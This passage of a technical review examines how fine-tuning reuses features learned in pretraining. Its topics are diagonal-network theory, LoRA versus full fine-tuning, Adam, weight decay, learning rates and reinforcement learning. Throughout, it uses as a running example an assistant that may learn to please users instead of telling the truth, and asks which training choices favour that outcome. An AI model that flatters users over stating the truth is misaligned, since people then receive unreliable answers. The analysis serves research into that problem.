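Reuse can save a great deal of data when the inherited features are the right ones. Suppose that s features are relevant to the new task, among d candidates. Let m be the number of relevant features that the network either lacks or has with the wrong sign, and f the number of irrelevant features it has inherited. If the labels contain no errors and the features vary independently of one another, Declèves and colleagues prove that fine-tuning very probably recovers the correct coefficients from a number of examples proportional to about

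s + f + m log d.

With a million candidate features and 100 relevant ones, this comes to about 1,480 for a network with no features from pretraining. If pretraining has supplied 95 of the 100 with the correct signs, it comes to about 170. These figures leave out a constant that the theorem doesn't specify, so only their ratio means much.

An inherited false feature adds only 1 to the total, whereas a missing or reversed true one adds about 14. But a feature incurs no penalty as long as it keeps its sign, whether it is true or false, so only the data can remove a false one. In the example, nothing in the data counts against pleasing, and the network comes to rely on it entirely. Adding a pleasing falsehood to the data with a target of 0 would correct this, as it does in the linear model, provided that training still reached an exact fit.

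Errors in the labels make false features harder to remove, because the true features can no longer fit every label exactly and the inherited false ones can fit some of the error without penalty. With enough data, the theorem for noisy labels guarantees that training stopped at the right moment will find every relevant feature and add no irrelevant ones. Inherited false features may remain, and Declèves and colleagues note that more data would not in general change this. But the theorem's limit on the overall error in the coefficients shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a false feature that survives training on a large, varied data set should usually have little influence.

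The network's tendency to use few features disappears with long training on noisy labels, so it matters when training stops. In one simulation, 40 of 300 candidate features were relevant. Training was divided into stages, with a new stage starting each time the set of active features changed. Error on new data was lowest after 33 stages. By the end of training, the network was using 297 features, and its error was more than 2,000 times that minimum.

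Declèves and colleagues compare fine-tuning with the weighted Lasso, a statistical method that penalizes the size of each coefficient, at a lower rate for inherited features. Because that rate is still above zero, the method keeps pushing the coefficients of irrelevant features toward zero, and given enough data it recovers exactly the relevant features. In the two-feature example, it would select truth over pleasing if the rate for the inherited feature were more than half the rate for a new one. It also ignores inherited signs, so a feature with the wrong sign does no harm. The guarantees for the two methods require different sample sizes, which sometimes favor fine-tuning and sometimes the weighted Lasso.

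Experiments on image classifiers suggest that real networks can inherit false features too. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) reports that doctoring a few pretraining images to plant a false cue could be enough for the cue to affect the fine-tuned model. In some settings, this happened even after the bias had been removed from the fine-tuning data. However, *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) reports that changing the fine-tuning data overcame biases from pretraining, often without hurting performance.

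The theory is consistent with both findings. If the fine-tuning data merely lack a false cue, the cue causes no errors during training, so nothing pushes the network to stop using it. Examples in which the cue points to the wrong answer do provide that push. This suggests that removing flattery from the training set may not be enough to get rid of sycophancy, and that a developer needs examples in which the pleasing answer is wrong.

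### Starting again from zero

Two other analyses of diagonal networks exclude the signs inherited from pretraining. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, and later Anguita and colleagues keep the pretrained first-layer weights but reset the output weights and rebalance the network so that it predicts zero on every input when fine-tuning begins. Anguita and colleagues explain that without this step the network would also favor features that keep their sign from pretraining, which would obscure the effect they wanted to measure.

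The reset can change the outcome. Suppose a network has learned (3, 0) from very small, balanced initial weights and then undergoes the reset. With target 6, fine-tuning still ends near (6, 0). With target −6, it ends near (−6, 0), whereas the network that kept its predictions ended at (0, −3). After a reset, the network reuses the old feature in whichever direction fits the data. The reset is a reasonable model of giving an image classifier a new output layer before fine-tuning. A language model usually starts fine-tuning with its pretrained outputs intact, so the version without the reset seems closer to the case of an assistant.

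The advantage of the reset is that Anguita and colleagues can work out how the initial weights, before any pretraining, affect fine-tuning. Let w and v be a feature's initial weights in the first and second layers. The absolute scale is c = w² + v², and the relative scale λ is (w² − v²)/c, which is negative when the second layer is larger. If b is the feature's coefficient after pretraining and the output weights are reset to zero, then fine-tuning ends at the fitting solution with the smallest total of

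q(β) = (r/4) × [1 − √(1 + z²) + z arcsinh(z)], where z = 2β/r and r = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (b/c)²)).

The quantity r acts as a threshold. For coefficients well below r, the penalty is about β²/(2r). Because this grows with the square of β, spreading weight over several features is penalized less than putting it all on one, as in the kernel regime. Well above r, the penalty grows almost in proportion to |β|, which favors using few features. Because r increases with b, features that were important in pretraining are penalized less.

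Following Lippl and Lindsey, Anguita and colleagues describe the penalty with two numbers. The ℓ-order is the percentage by which the penalty rises when the fine-tuned coefficient grows by 1 percent. It is 1 when the penalty favors using few features and 2 when it favors spreading across many. Pretraining dependence is the percentage by which the penalty changes when the pretrained coefficient grows by 1 percent. It lies between 0, where pretraining makes no difference, and −1, where doubling the pretrained coefficient halves the penalty. The two numbers define four regimes. The last column applies them to the example with target 6, for a network that had learned (3, 0) before its reset.

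| Regime | ℓ-order | Pretraining dependence | Where it arises | Example ends near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learning, independent of pretraining | 1 | 0 | Second layer much larger than the first (λ near −1) | (0, 3) |
| Kernel, dependent on pretraining | 2 | −1 | Very small weights, first layer larger (λ near 1) | (6, 0) |
| Kernel, independent of pretraining | 2 | 0 | Very large weights | (1.2, 2.4) |
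| Feature learning, dependent on pretraining | below 2 | below 0 | Small weights, intermediate λ | (5.7, 0.1), for λ = −0.9 and c = 0.001 |

The balance between the layers matters because the reset erases the output weights, so only the first layer carries anything over from pretraining. If most of the learning in pretraining happened in the second layer, little remains, and the network behaves much as if it were starting from small random weights. If most of it happened in the first layer, the old features are strong enough to fit the new data with little change.

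No choice of initial weights gives the strongest form of both tendencies. Anguita and colleagues prove that the sum of ℓ-order and pretraining dependence always lies between 1 and 2, so a dependence of −1 requires an ℓ-order of 2. Lippl and Lindsey had earlier shown that the sum is exactly 1 for very small initial weights, because doubling both the pretrained and the fine-tuned coefficient then doubles the cost. With such weights, any increase in reuse weakens the preference for few features.

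Anguita and colleagues find that the regime that generalizes best depends on how many features the two tasks share. If they share none, independence from pretraining works best. If they share all of them, the kernel regime that depends on pretraining works best. If the new task needs only a few of the old features, the fourth regime is best, because it favors reusing old features and using few of them. This last case may be the closest to fine-tuning an assistant, since a base model has learned far more than any one task requires. But if truth and pleasing are both among the old features, a network that uses only a few of them could still pick the wrong one.

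### Signs of reuse in larger networks

Anguita and colleagues tested the predictions on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. They pretrained it on 98 of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and fine-tuned it to tell the other two apart, repeating this with 50 random choices of categories. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers improved accuracy after fine-tuning, as the theory predicts for a negative λ. Larger weights throughout the network reduced accuracy. The settings for the earlier layers didn't always rank in the expected order, although those differences were not statistically significant. Smaller weights in the earlier layers also helped with the Adam optimizer, with a 60/40 split of the categories, and when the fine-tuning task used photographs of house numbers instead.

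They also looked for reuse inside the network by estimating how many independent directions its internal activity varied in. In the fourth regime, fine-tuning should reduce this number, and nearly all the remaining directions should come from pretraining. The final layer showed this pattern under each change to the initial weights that the theory recommends.

Lippl and Lindsey had found something similar with the same photographs. In their experiments, ResNet-18 showed the pattern only after they shrank all its weights between pretraining and fine-tuning, which also improved its accuracy. A Vision Transformer, which uses the same type of architecture as language models, showed the pattern without any rescaling, and rescaling in either direction made it less accurate. This suggests that transformers reuse a selection of their old features by default, though the evidence comes from small image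 models. Anguita and colleagues add some evidence from a one-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic, where only the remainder after division matters. Smaller initial weights in its input layer generally helped, and fine-tuning was noticeably harder when the new divisor shared no prime factors with the old ones.

All of these experiments measured accuracy on new examples of the fine-tuning task. None tested which of two features a network relies on after fine-tuning when both fit the training data equally well. The experiments support the claim that real networks reuse features and that the initial weights affect how much, but they don't show that reuse would decide whether a network learns to tell the truth or to please.

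Diagonal networks also leave out one way fine-tuning can lose what pretraining taught, which is by altering the features themselves. Their features are fixed properties of the input, and training can only change how strongly the network uses each one. In most networks, the features depend on weights that fine-tuning changes. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study a small nonlinear network that has inherited all but one of the features it needs. They prove that the network can learn the missing feature while the old ones stay almost unchanged, if the output layer learns much faster than the layer below it and the unit that is free to learn the feature starts very small. The number of examples this takes doesn't depend on how many features the network has inherited.

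In their simulation, the network had inherited 20 features and learned from 4,000 examples. Ordinary fine-tuning, which uses one learning rate for every layer, distorted the inherited features from the start of training and made larger errors on new data than training the output layer faster did. Training the output layer faster kept the distortion low, and so did penalising the lower layer for moving away from its pretrained weights. All three methods started from the same pretrained weights and fitted the training data almost perfectly, so the training procedure caused the difference in what they preserved.

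## How do the optimizer, the adapter and the length of training change the bias?

Two developers who fine-tune the same pretrained model on the same data can get models that rely on different features if they use different optimizers or learning rates, or if only one of them uses LoRA. So the proximity bias varies between fine-tuning setups. Which solution is nearest depends on how the network stores its functions and how the optimizer takes its steps, and in practice training often moves the weights farther than necessary.

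### Distance depends on how the function is written

A network that multiplies its input by one weight, u, and then by another, v, outputs a straight line with slope uv. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give a slope of 1, so the two networks' outputs are identical. If the fine-tuning data have a slope of 2, the nearest weights to (1, 1) that fit are about (1.41, 1.41), a move of 0.59. From (10, 0.1), doubling v is enough, a move of about 0.1. Gradient descent with small steps ends almost exactly at these points. The function changes in the same way in both cases, but the first network's weights move about six times as far.

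Large networks can also make the same predictions with different weights. In a transformer's attention layers, for example, one can multiply certain weights by ten and divide the weights that act on their output by ten without changing any prediction.

The way a network stores its features also affects which features fine-tuning strengthens. Suppose the assistant's score for an answer is the sum of two such products, one for how pleasing the answer is and one for how true. The weights (u, v) are (10, 0.1) for pleasing and (1, 1) for truth, so both slopes start at 1. The model is then trained on a single answer that is equally pleasing and true, which it scores at 2 when the target is 4. Each slope rises at a rate proportional to u² + v², which is about 100 for pleasing and 2 for truth. The slopes end at about 2.96 for pleasing and 1.04 for truth, although neither the model's initial behavior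 nor the data favored pleasing.

A LoRA adapter freezes a weight matrix W and adds to it the product of two narrow trainable matrices, B and A. B starts at zero, so at first the adapter has no effect. According to *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026), the closest-solution theorem applies to both full fine-tuning and LoRA in the kernel regime, but to different parameters. Gradient descent fits the data with the smallest change in the entries of W under full fine-tuning, and with the smallest change in the entries of A and B under LoRA.

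These solutions can be quite different. In the earlier two-weight example, full fine-tuning from (3, 0) ends at (3.6, 1.2). The smallest adapter adds a multiple of a randomly drawn direction to the weights. If training mainly adjusts the multiple, the direction (1, 0) leads to (6, 0), which relies entirely on pleasing, and the direction (0, 1) leads to (3, 1.5). Real adapters contain more directions, and training adjusts the directions too, so one random draw should matter much less than in this example.

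### Adam doesn't look for the nearest weights

The closest-solution theorem is about plain gradient descent, not Adam or AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's recent size, so each weight changes by roughly the same amount per step, whether its gradient is large or small.

In the two-weight example, truth is the larger feature, so plain gradient descent changes the weight for truth twice as much as the weight for pleasing. Adam changes both by the same amount. With a target of 6, these are the endpoints.

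| Start | Gradient descent ends at | Adam ends at |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1.2, 2.4) | (2, 2) |
| (0.5, 0) | (1.6, 2.2) | (2.33, 1.83) |
| (3, 0) | (3.6, 1.2) | (4, 1) |

All six endpoints fit the data, and Adam's are always farther from the start. In the middle row, the model trained with gradient descent favors truth, while the one trained with Adam favors pleasing. Adam raises both weights equally, so any lead that pleasing has at the start survives, whereas under gradient descent it survives only if it is greater than 1. Adam therefore preserves the starting model's preference more reliably here, even though it ends farther away.

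*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes each optimizer step as the change that lowers the loss fastest among all changes up to a certain size. Optimizers differ in how they measure size. Plain gradient descent uses ordinary distance, and Adam roughly uses the largest change to any single weight. Muon, a newer optimizer, measures a change to a weight matrix by the most it could stretch an input. With one training example, Adam therefore reaches the solution that keeps the largest change to any single weight as small as possible. With many examples, the direction in which a weight should move can reverse during training, and the endpoint depends on the path.

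Liu and colleagues pretrained GPT-2-small, an early language model, once with AdamW and once with Muon. They fine-tuned both versions on math, coding and instruction following, and measured forgetting by how much worse the models became at predicting pretraining text. Full fine-tuning with the same optimizer as in pretraining gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting. Stochastic gradient descent was the closest tested method to the one in the theorem. Models fine-tuned with it learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot significantly more for the same amount of learning. This would be surprising if staying close to the pretrained weights, measured by ordinary distance, preserved old knowledge.

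Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the direction of a change to the weights matters as well as its distance. Near the end of pretraining the loss is roughly flat, so how much a small move raises the loss depends on how sharply the loss curves upward in that direction. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, a move of 0.1 in the first raises the loss as much as a move of 1 in the second. They argue, under simplifying assumptions, that each optimizer leaves the model in a region with a particular pattern of curvature, and that updates from the same optimizer suit that pattern best.

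Adam also undermines a step in the theory of diagonal networks, which relies on the imbalance between the layers staying constant during training. That imbalance determines how large a head start old features get. A LoRA adapter has a similar two-layer form and starts out very unbalanced, because B is zero and A isn't. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that AdamW can change this imbalance during training. An adapter may therefore start in one regime and move toward another.

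### Weight decay pulls toward zero

Weight decay pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step, unlike the penalty that Rahimi Afzal and colleagues studied, which pulls the weights toward their pretrained values.

Weight decay usually pulls the weights toward zero only weakly during fine-tuning. At each step, AdamW multiplies each weight by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the decay rate. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay rate of 0.1, this shrinks each weight by one part in a million per step, or about 1 percent over 10,000 steps if gradient updates don't offset it.

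Even 1 percent is not negligible next to the changes that fine-tuning makes. In *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after several kinds of post-training, and found that one supervised run changed the weights by 0.83 percent of their overall size and one reinforcement learning run by 0.07 percent. But reinforcement learning often uses a much lower learning rate. At a rate of 0.000001, the same weight decay setting would shrink the weights by only 0.01 percent in 1,000 steps.

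With enough training, weight decay would erase the influence of the starting point, at least in a linear model. Gradient descent from (3, 0) first reaches weights near (3.6, 1.2), which fit the data almost exactly. The data loss is flat along the line of solutions, so weight decay then slowly moves the weights along it toward the smallest solution, near (1.2, 2.4). If weight decay shrinks the weights by one part in a million per step, the model would start to favor truth after roughly 1.1 million steps. Fine-tuning runs are far shorter, so weight decay probably does little to weaken an inherited preference.

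Weight decay pulls the model away from its pretrained weights in full fine-tuning but toward them in LoRA. LoRA freezes the pretrained matrix, so decay acts only on the adapter matrices A and B. As they shrink, the adapter's contribution goes to zero and the model returns to its pretrained weights.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA can favor different features

The most direct evidence against a universal proximity bias comes from *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning*, which compares the two methods. According to its abstract, full fine-tuning showed a strong simplicity bias whatever the downstream task, while LoRA consistently favoured features already prevalent in the pretraining data, which the paper calls a "similarity bias".

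If this holds for goals as well as features, the developer's choice of method matters a great deal. Suppose pleasing is the simpler rule for the two base models from earlier, one trained mostly on textbooks and the other on friendly conversation. Full fine-tuning would tend to teach both models to please, while LoRA would tend to make the textbook model truthful and teach the conversation model to please. The from-scratch simplicity prior would better predict the results of full fine-tuning, even though that training starts from pretrained weights, and proximity bias would better predict the results of LoRA.

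Extending the result that far calls for caution. Simple features are often common ones, so only features that are simple but rare, or common but complex, can separate the explanations. Simplicity also depends on what the network has already learned, because a feature that would be complex for a random network may be easy to read off from a pretrained one. Pretraining could therefore still determine a good deal even if full fine-tuning has a simplicity bias.

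An older experiment with image classifiers illustrates how a bias toward simplicity and a bias toward the starting weights can act in sequence. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (2023) used Dominoes, a synthetic data set in which each image joins a simple picture to a complex one and the simple picture can serve as a shortcut. Training adjusted only the output layer first, then the whole network. Countermeasures against the shortcut worked better in the first stage than in the second, by up to 4 percent for one method. The second stage may have been too late because it started with an output layer that already relied on the simple picture.

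### LoRA's new directions

In one respect, weights trained with LoRA look less like the pretrained weights than fully fine-tuned weights do, which weakens one reason to expect LoRA to favor familiar features. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) broke weight matrices into singular vectors, the directions along which a matrix stretches its input, ranked by how strongly it does so. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the pretrained directions. LoRA added strong new directions that resembled none of the old ones, which the paper calls "intruder dimensions".

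These intruder directions appeared in RoBERTa-base, the small model from the kernel experiments, and in LLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-weight model fine-tuned on math or code. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had them among their ten strongest directions. The intruders disappeared when the adapter's rank was high enough (2,048 in one math model), which suggests that low rank helps cause them. The adapter's random initialization did not affect this structure.

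Despite the intruders, LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning, even when both did equally well on the new task. The forgetting that did occur came largely from the intruders. Shuttleworth and colleagues showed this by weakening the strongest intruder in each matrix after training. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on math, reducing these intruders to 30 percent of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1 percent. Weakening pretrained directions of similar strength increased forgetting. So some of LoRA's changes were unnecessary for the task, much as ordinary training moved RoBERTa-base's weights farther than its accuracy required.

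LoRA doesn't always forget less than full fine-tuning. It forgot more at high learning rates. It also did worse when RoBERTa-base learned six tasks in sequence, because each task added its own intruder dimensions.

Liu and colleagues dispute that LoRA has an advantage over full fine-tuning. They varied the learning rate for both methods and found that for any LoRA model they could find a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. LoRA looks better if each method is tested only at the rate where it learns best, because full fine-tuning forgets a lot at its best rate. Their result held for GPT-2-small and for LLaMA2-7B on math. This doesn't directly contradict the finding about similarity bias, since forgetting and the choice of features are different measurements. But it does mean that a comparison at one learning rate is weak evidence about the methods in general.

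With common settings, LoRA tends to stay closer to the pretrained model than full fine-tuning does. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which LoRA shifted the probabilities of a model's outputs less than full fine-tuning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) measured a weight change about seven times smaller with LoRA in reinforcement learning, although the runs also differed in model size and number of steps. Part of that difference is by design, because LoRA left the layers that read in words and produce the final predictions unchanged.

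Staying closer to the pretrained weights doesn't prevent a model from learning the behavior that training rewards. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used LoRA to teach reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. The models became about as safe as with full fine-tuning and kept most of their reasoning ability. But the refusal examples showed the models directly what to do, so the experiment doesn't test which of two goals a model acquires when its data fit both.

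### Small and large steps reach different models

In a linear model trained by gradient descent with steps small enough to converge, the learning rate affects how quickly training reaches the nearest solution, but not which solution it reaches. In language models, the learning rate seems to affect both.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four language models of about a billion weights each on conversations with an assistant. They kept the learning rate constant within each run after a warm-up, and compared runs at the same training loss. Models trained with higher learning rates did worse on six tests of general ability. Their internal features had also turned farther from those of the base model, measured by the angle between the main directions in which each model's activity varies.

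Rofin and colleagues recomputed each of the first 100 steps of one run at different lengths. Doubling a step's length roughly doubled how far the features turned but less than doubled the drop in loss, because the loss flattens out along the step. This appears to be why a run with large steps changes its features more for the same improvement in loss.

Rofin and colleagues say that differences in how far the weights moved can't easily explain the gap, since all the runs reached the same loss. That argument seems weak, because weights that fit the data equally well can lie at very different distances from the pretrained weights. Runs with large steps may have ended farther away. Whichever explanation is right, proximity bias is stronger when the steps are small, and a developer can weaken it by raising the learning rate.

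The same paper found this effect in a diagonal network that had inherited both features the new task needed and features it didn't. When training computed each gradient from a few random examples, small steps left the unneeded features largely in place, while large steps removed much of them. Declèves and colleagues had shown that inherited false features can survive fine-tuning without worsening the fit to the training data, but their analysis assumes very small steps. Larger steps might help to remove an inherited habit of flattery even when the data don't discourage it. They would probably also remove useful knowledge, because nothing in the process distinguishes a bad habit from a fact that the fine-tuning data don't use.

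### Longer pretraining makes the same distance matter more

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, held on to what it had learned less firmly after longer pretraining. They fine-tuned versions saved at different points in pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. But after fine-tuning on assistant conversations, the version with 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 percent worse at following instructions than the one with 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent worse on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. A 7-billion-weight model from the same family showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

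Springer and colleagues then trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million weights, from scratch and added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. This directly shows that equal distances in weight space can have unequal effects on behavior.

They also prove a version of the result for two-layer linear networks with d inputs and d outputs, which learn the features of a task one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the pretraining loss by σ². But noise in one layer passes through the other, so each new feature also increases the loss caused by noise by 2dγ²σ, where γ sets the size of the noise. If d is 100 and γ is 0.05, learning any feature weaker than 0.5 makes the network worse once the noise is added. Late in pretraining, only weak features are left to learn. A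 penalty on distance from the pretrained weights can postpone the same kind of decline in fine-tuning, but the network then learns the new task less well.

Rofin and colleagues attribute forgetting after fine-tuning to the learning rate used in pretraining rather than to the number of tokens. Developers usually lower the rate toward the end of pretraining, which lets the model settle into a region where the loss curves more sharply. Gradient descent is stable only while this sharpness stays below 2 divided by the learning rate, so halving the rate doubles the limit. In SmolLM3-3B, whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the point in pretraining where the rate began to fall. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation and that they haven't retrained the model with another schedule.

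The experiments with small models count somewhat against their explanation. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero over training in each of those models, and sensitivity still rose with the number of tokens. But longer runs on this schedule also spend more steps at low learning rates, so the effect of more tokens is hard to separate from the effect of more low-rate steps.

Other pretraining settings matter too. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn*, found that models pretrained with stronger weight decay than the usual 0.1 did better after fine-tuning, and that the base model with the lowest loss wasn't always the best one to start from. Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier (2026), in *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning*, prove for a simple type of network that strong pretraining can slow LoRA down at the start, even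 when the old and new tasks are closely related. How easily fine-tuning changes a model therefore depends on how the developer pretrained it, and the amount of pretraining is a poor measure of this.

### Does long reinforcement learning weaken the pull?

Developers now run reinforcement learning for thousands of steps, which could weaken the influence of the pretrained weights, but the size of the steps limits how quickly this can happen. Adam typically moves each weight by at most about the learning rate in one step. At a learning rate of 0.000001, 10,000 steps could move a weight by up to 0.01 if they all went in the same direction, which is half the value of a weight of 0.02. If the steps went up and down at random, the typical movement would be only 0.0001, or 0.5 percent of that weight. Small changes in the weights can therefore result from small steps that partly cancel out, and they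 aren't by themselves evidence that training favours nearby solutions.

Longer training sometimes moves the weights farther from their pretrained values. *DeLoRA* (2025) found that the distance kept growing throughout LoRA fine-tuning in an image-generation experiment. The results were typically best between 1,000 and 1,400 steps and then got worse.

There is less evidence on training length for reinforcement learning. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. In one run, the share of unchanged weights fell slowly and seemed to level off at around 80 percent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained for about 8,000 steps, more than 20 times as many as in that run, had 86 percent of its weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude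 that length matters mostly early in training.

But DeepSeek-R1-Zero is also a far larger model, and they found that larger models within a family tend to have more unchanged weights. The share of unchanged weights also doesn't measure how far the other weights moved. A long run could keep pushing the same 14 percent of the weights farther from their starting values without changing that share.

Yu and colleagues report both measures for models with 1.5 billion weights. DeepScaleR and JustRL are reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. The supervised runs used fixed data, with one of these two models as the teacher.

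| Training | Change relative to the size of the weights | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, DeepScaleR | 0.07% | 78% |
| Reinforcement learning, JustRL | 0.50% | 35% |
| Supervised, DeepScaleR as teacher | 0.83% | 27% |
| Supervised, JustRL as teacher | 0.72% | 29% |

JustRL moved about seven times as far as the other reinforcement learning run and more than half as far as the supervised runs, so reinforcement learning doesn't always make tiny changes. Yu and colleagues describe JustRL's change as atypically large. The two reinforcement learning models also come from different training recipes, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the length of training was responsible.

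None of these measurements tracks a model's goal over time, and long reinforcement learning might leave an inherited goal unchanged. A common method, GRPO, samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If all the responses earn the same reward, every comparison gives zero and the reward no longer changes the weights. Once the assistant reliably gives answers that are both true and pleasing, thousands of further steps on the same prompts therefore don't push it toward either goal. A longer run would help if it included more prompts where the two goals conflict. To test whether length itself matters, one could train two base models with opposite leanings on the same ambiguous prompts for longer and longer, and check whether they ever converge on questions where the true answer is unwelcome.

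## Does reinforcement learning stay close in weights or in outputs?

Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model's outputs close to the starting model's, and closeness in outputs seems to predict forgetting better than closeness in weights. On this basis, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) propose a rival to proximity bias in *RL's Razor*. They argue that among the many ways to succeed at a new task, reinforcement learning favors the one with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. The pretrained model would still shape the result, but through the answers it already tends to give.

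### Training on the model's own answers

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on math problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, one task at a time. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a robot, to pick up a can in a simulator. For each task, they trained some models with supervised fine-tuning and others with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. They left out the common penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, so the training method itself must have kept the models close.

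Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting by testing the language models on unrelated abilities such as common sense, factual knowledge and programming. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between new-task accuracy and forgetting. With reinforcement learning, scores on the unrelated abilities barely fell as accuracy on the new task improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only with a great deal of forgetting, especially in math.

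Two differences between the methods might explain this. Reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning it trains on answers sampled from the model being trained. It also makes wrong answers less likely, whereas supervised fine-tuning only imitates good ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of these differences by comparing four methods on the chemistry questions.

| Method | Answers used in training | Pushes wrong answers down? | KL divergence at equal accuracy |
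|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model's own | Yes | Smaller |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model's own | No | Smaller |
| SimPO | From other sources | Yes | Larger |
| Supervised fine-tuning | From other sources | No | Larger |

Models trained with the two on-policy methods also forgot less. One of these methods, 1–0 Reinforce, amounts to supervised training on the model's own correct answers, sampled afresh as it learns. It doesn't penalise wrong answers, so such penalties can't explain the reduced forgetting.

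Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2026) came to the same conclusion with models of up to 8 billion weights. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions, supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 11.1 points but lowered the average on other tasks by 38.5 points. GRPO raised accuracy by 14.6 points without lowering that average. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

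On-policy training doesn't always prevent forgetting, though. In a simulation with bell-shaped distributions, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

### Outputs predict forgetting better than weights

Running reinforcement learning to completion on many language models takes a lot of compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the best predictor of forgetting in a small network. They pretrained it on images of handwritten digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. The network could label a picture of a 4 as any even digit and be marked correct, so many different patterns of output were perfectly accurate. They measured forgetting by how much worse the network became at recognizing clothing.

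For each measure of how much the network had changed, a curve was fitted to predict forgetting. The curve's R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that it accounts for.

| What changed | R² |
|---|---|
| Outputs, forward KL divergence | 0.96 |
| Outputs, reverse KL divergence | 0.93 |
| Outputs, total variation | 0.80 |
| Outputs, ordinary (L2) distance | 0.56 |
| Internal activity, two measures | 0.52 and 0.55 |
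| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Weights, scaled by their effect on the old task | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |

Forward KL averages the change over answers the starting model would give, and reverse KL averages it over answers the fine-tuned model would give. Shenfeld and colleagues measured both on the new task, so a developer could estimate forgetting without testing any old abilities. Weight changes predicted forgetting much less well. Some large changes caused no forgetting, and some small ones did. In the experiments with different optimizers, too, both the direction and the size of the weight change mattered.

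Shenfeld and colleagues also manipulated the KL divergence directly. They worked out which labels would make the small network fully accurate with the least change in its outputs, then used them for supervised training. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So the low KL divergence, rather than something else about reinforcement learning, seems to protect old abilities.

The evidence from language models is weaker, with KL divergence accounting for 71 percent of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noisy measurements, but other researchers have found real exceptions. Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.52, or about 27 percent of the variation. Reinforcement learning had the smallest KL divergence and the least forgetting in their runs, but among the supervised runs, a larger divergence didn't always mean more forgetting.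 In one comparison, a model with a KL divergence of 39 lost 34.6 points on other tasks, while one with a divergence of 48 lost 28.9. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that larger KL divergence went with more forgetting on one task but often with less on another, though each comparison included only six runs.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found a more direct counterexample in the same Qwen model. Their reinforcement learning model forgot less than their supervised one, even though its outputs had moved farther. It kept about 68 percent of the attention heads (components that pass information between words) that the starting model used for the task, compared with 52 percent for the supervised model. But they applied reinforcement learning after supervised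 fine-tuning and measured KL divergence on old tasks instead of the new one, so their result doesn't directly test the relation that Shenfeld and colleagues propose.

Changes in outputs could explain some of the variation in forgetting among supervised runs. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), supervised training on answers from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model, whose own answers were presumably more like Qwen3-32B's. Overall, KL divergence looks like a useful but rough guide to forgetting in language models, and the comparison where it clearly predicts better than weight distance comes from a very small network.

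### Why most weights seemed not to move

Mukherjee and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning left most weights unchanged, which seemed to show that it stays close in weights as well as in outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the unchanged weights to the number format. When they repeated their training with 32-bit numbers instead of the 16-bit format bfloat16, the models performed identically but no longer had unchanged weights.

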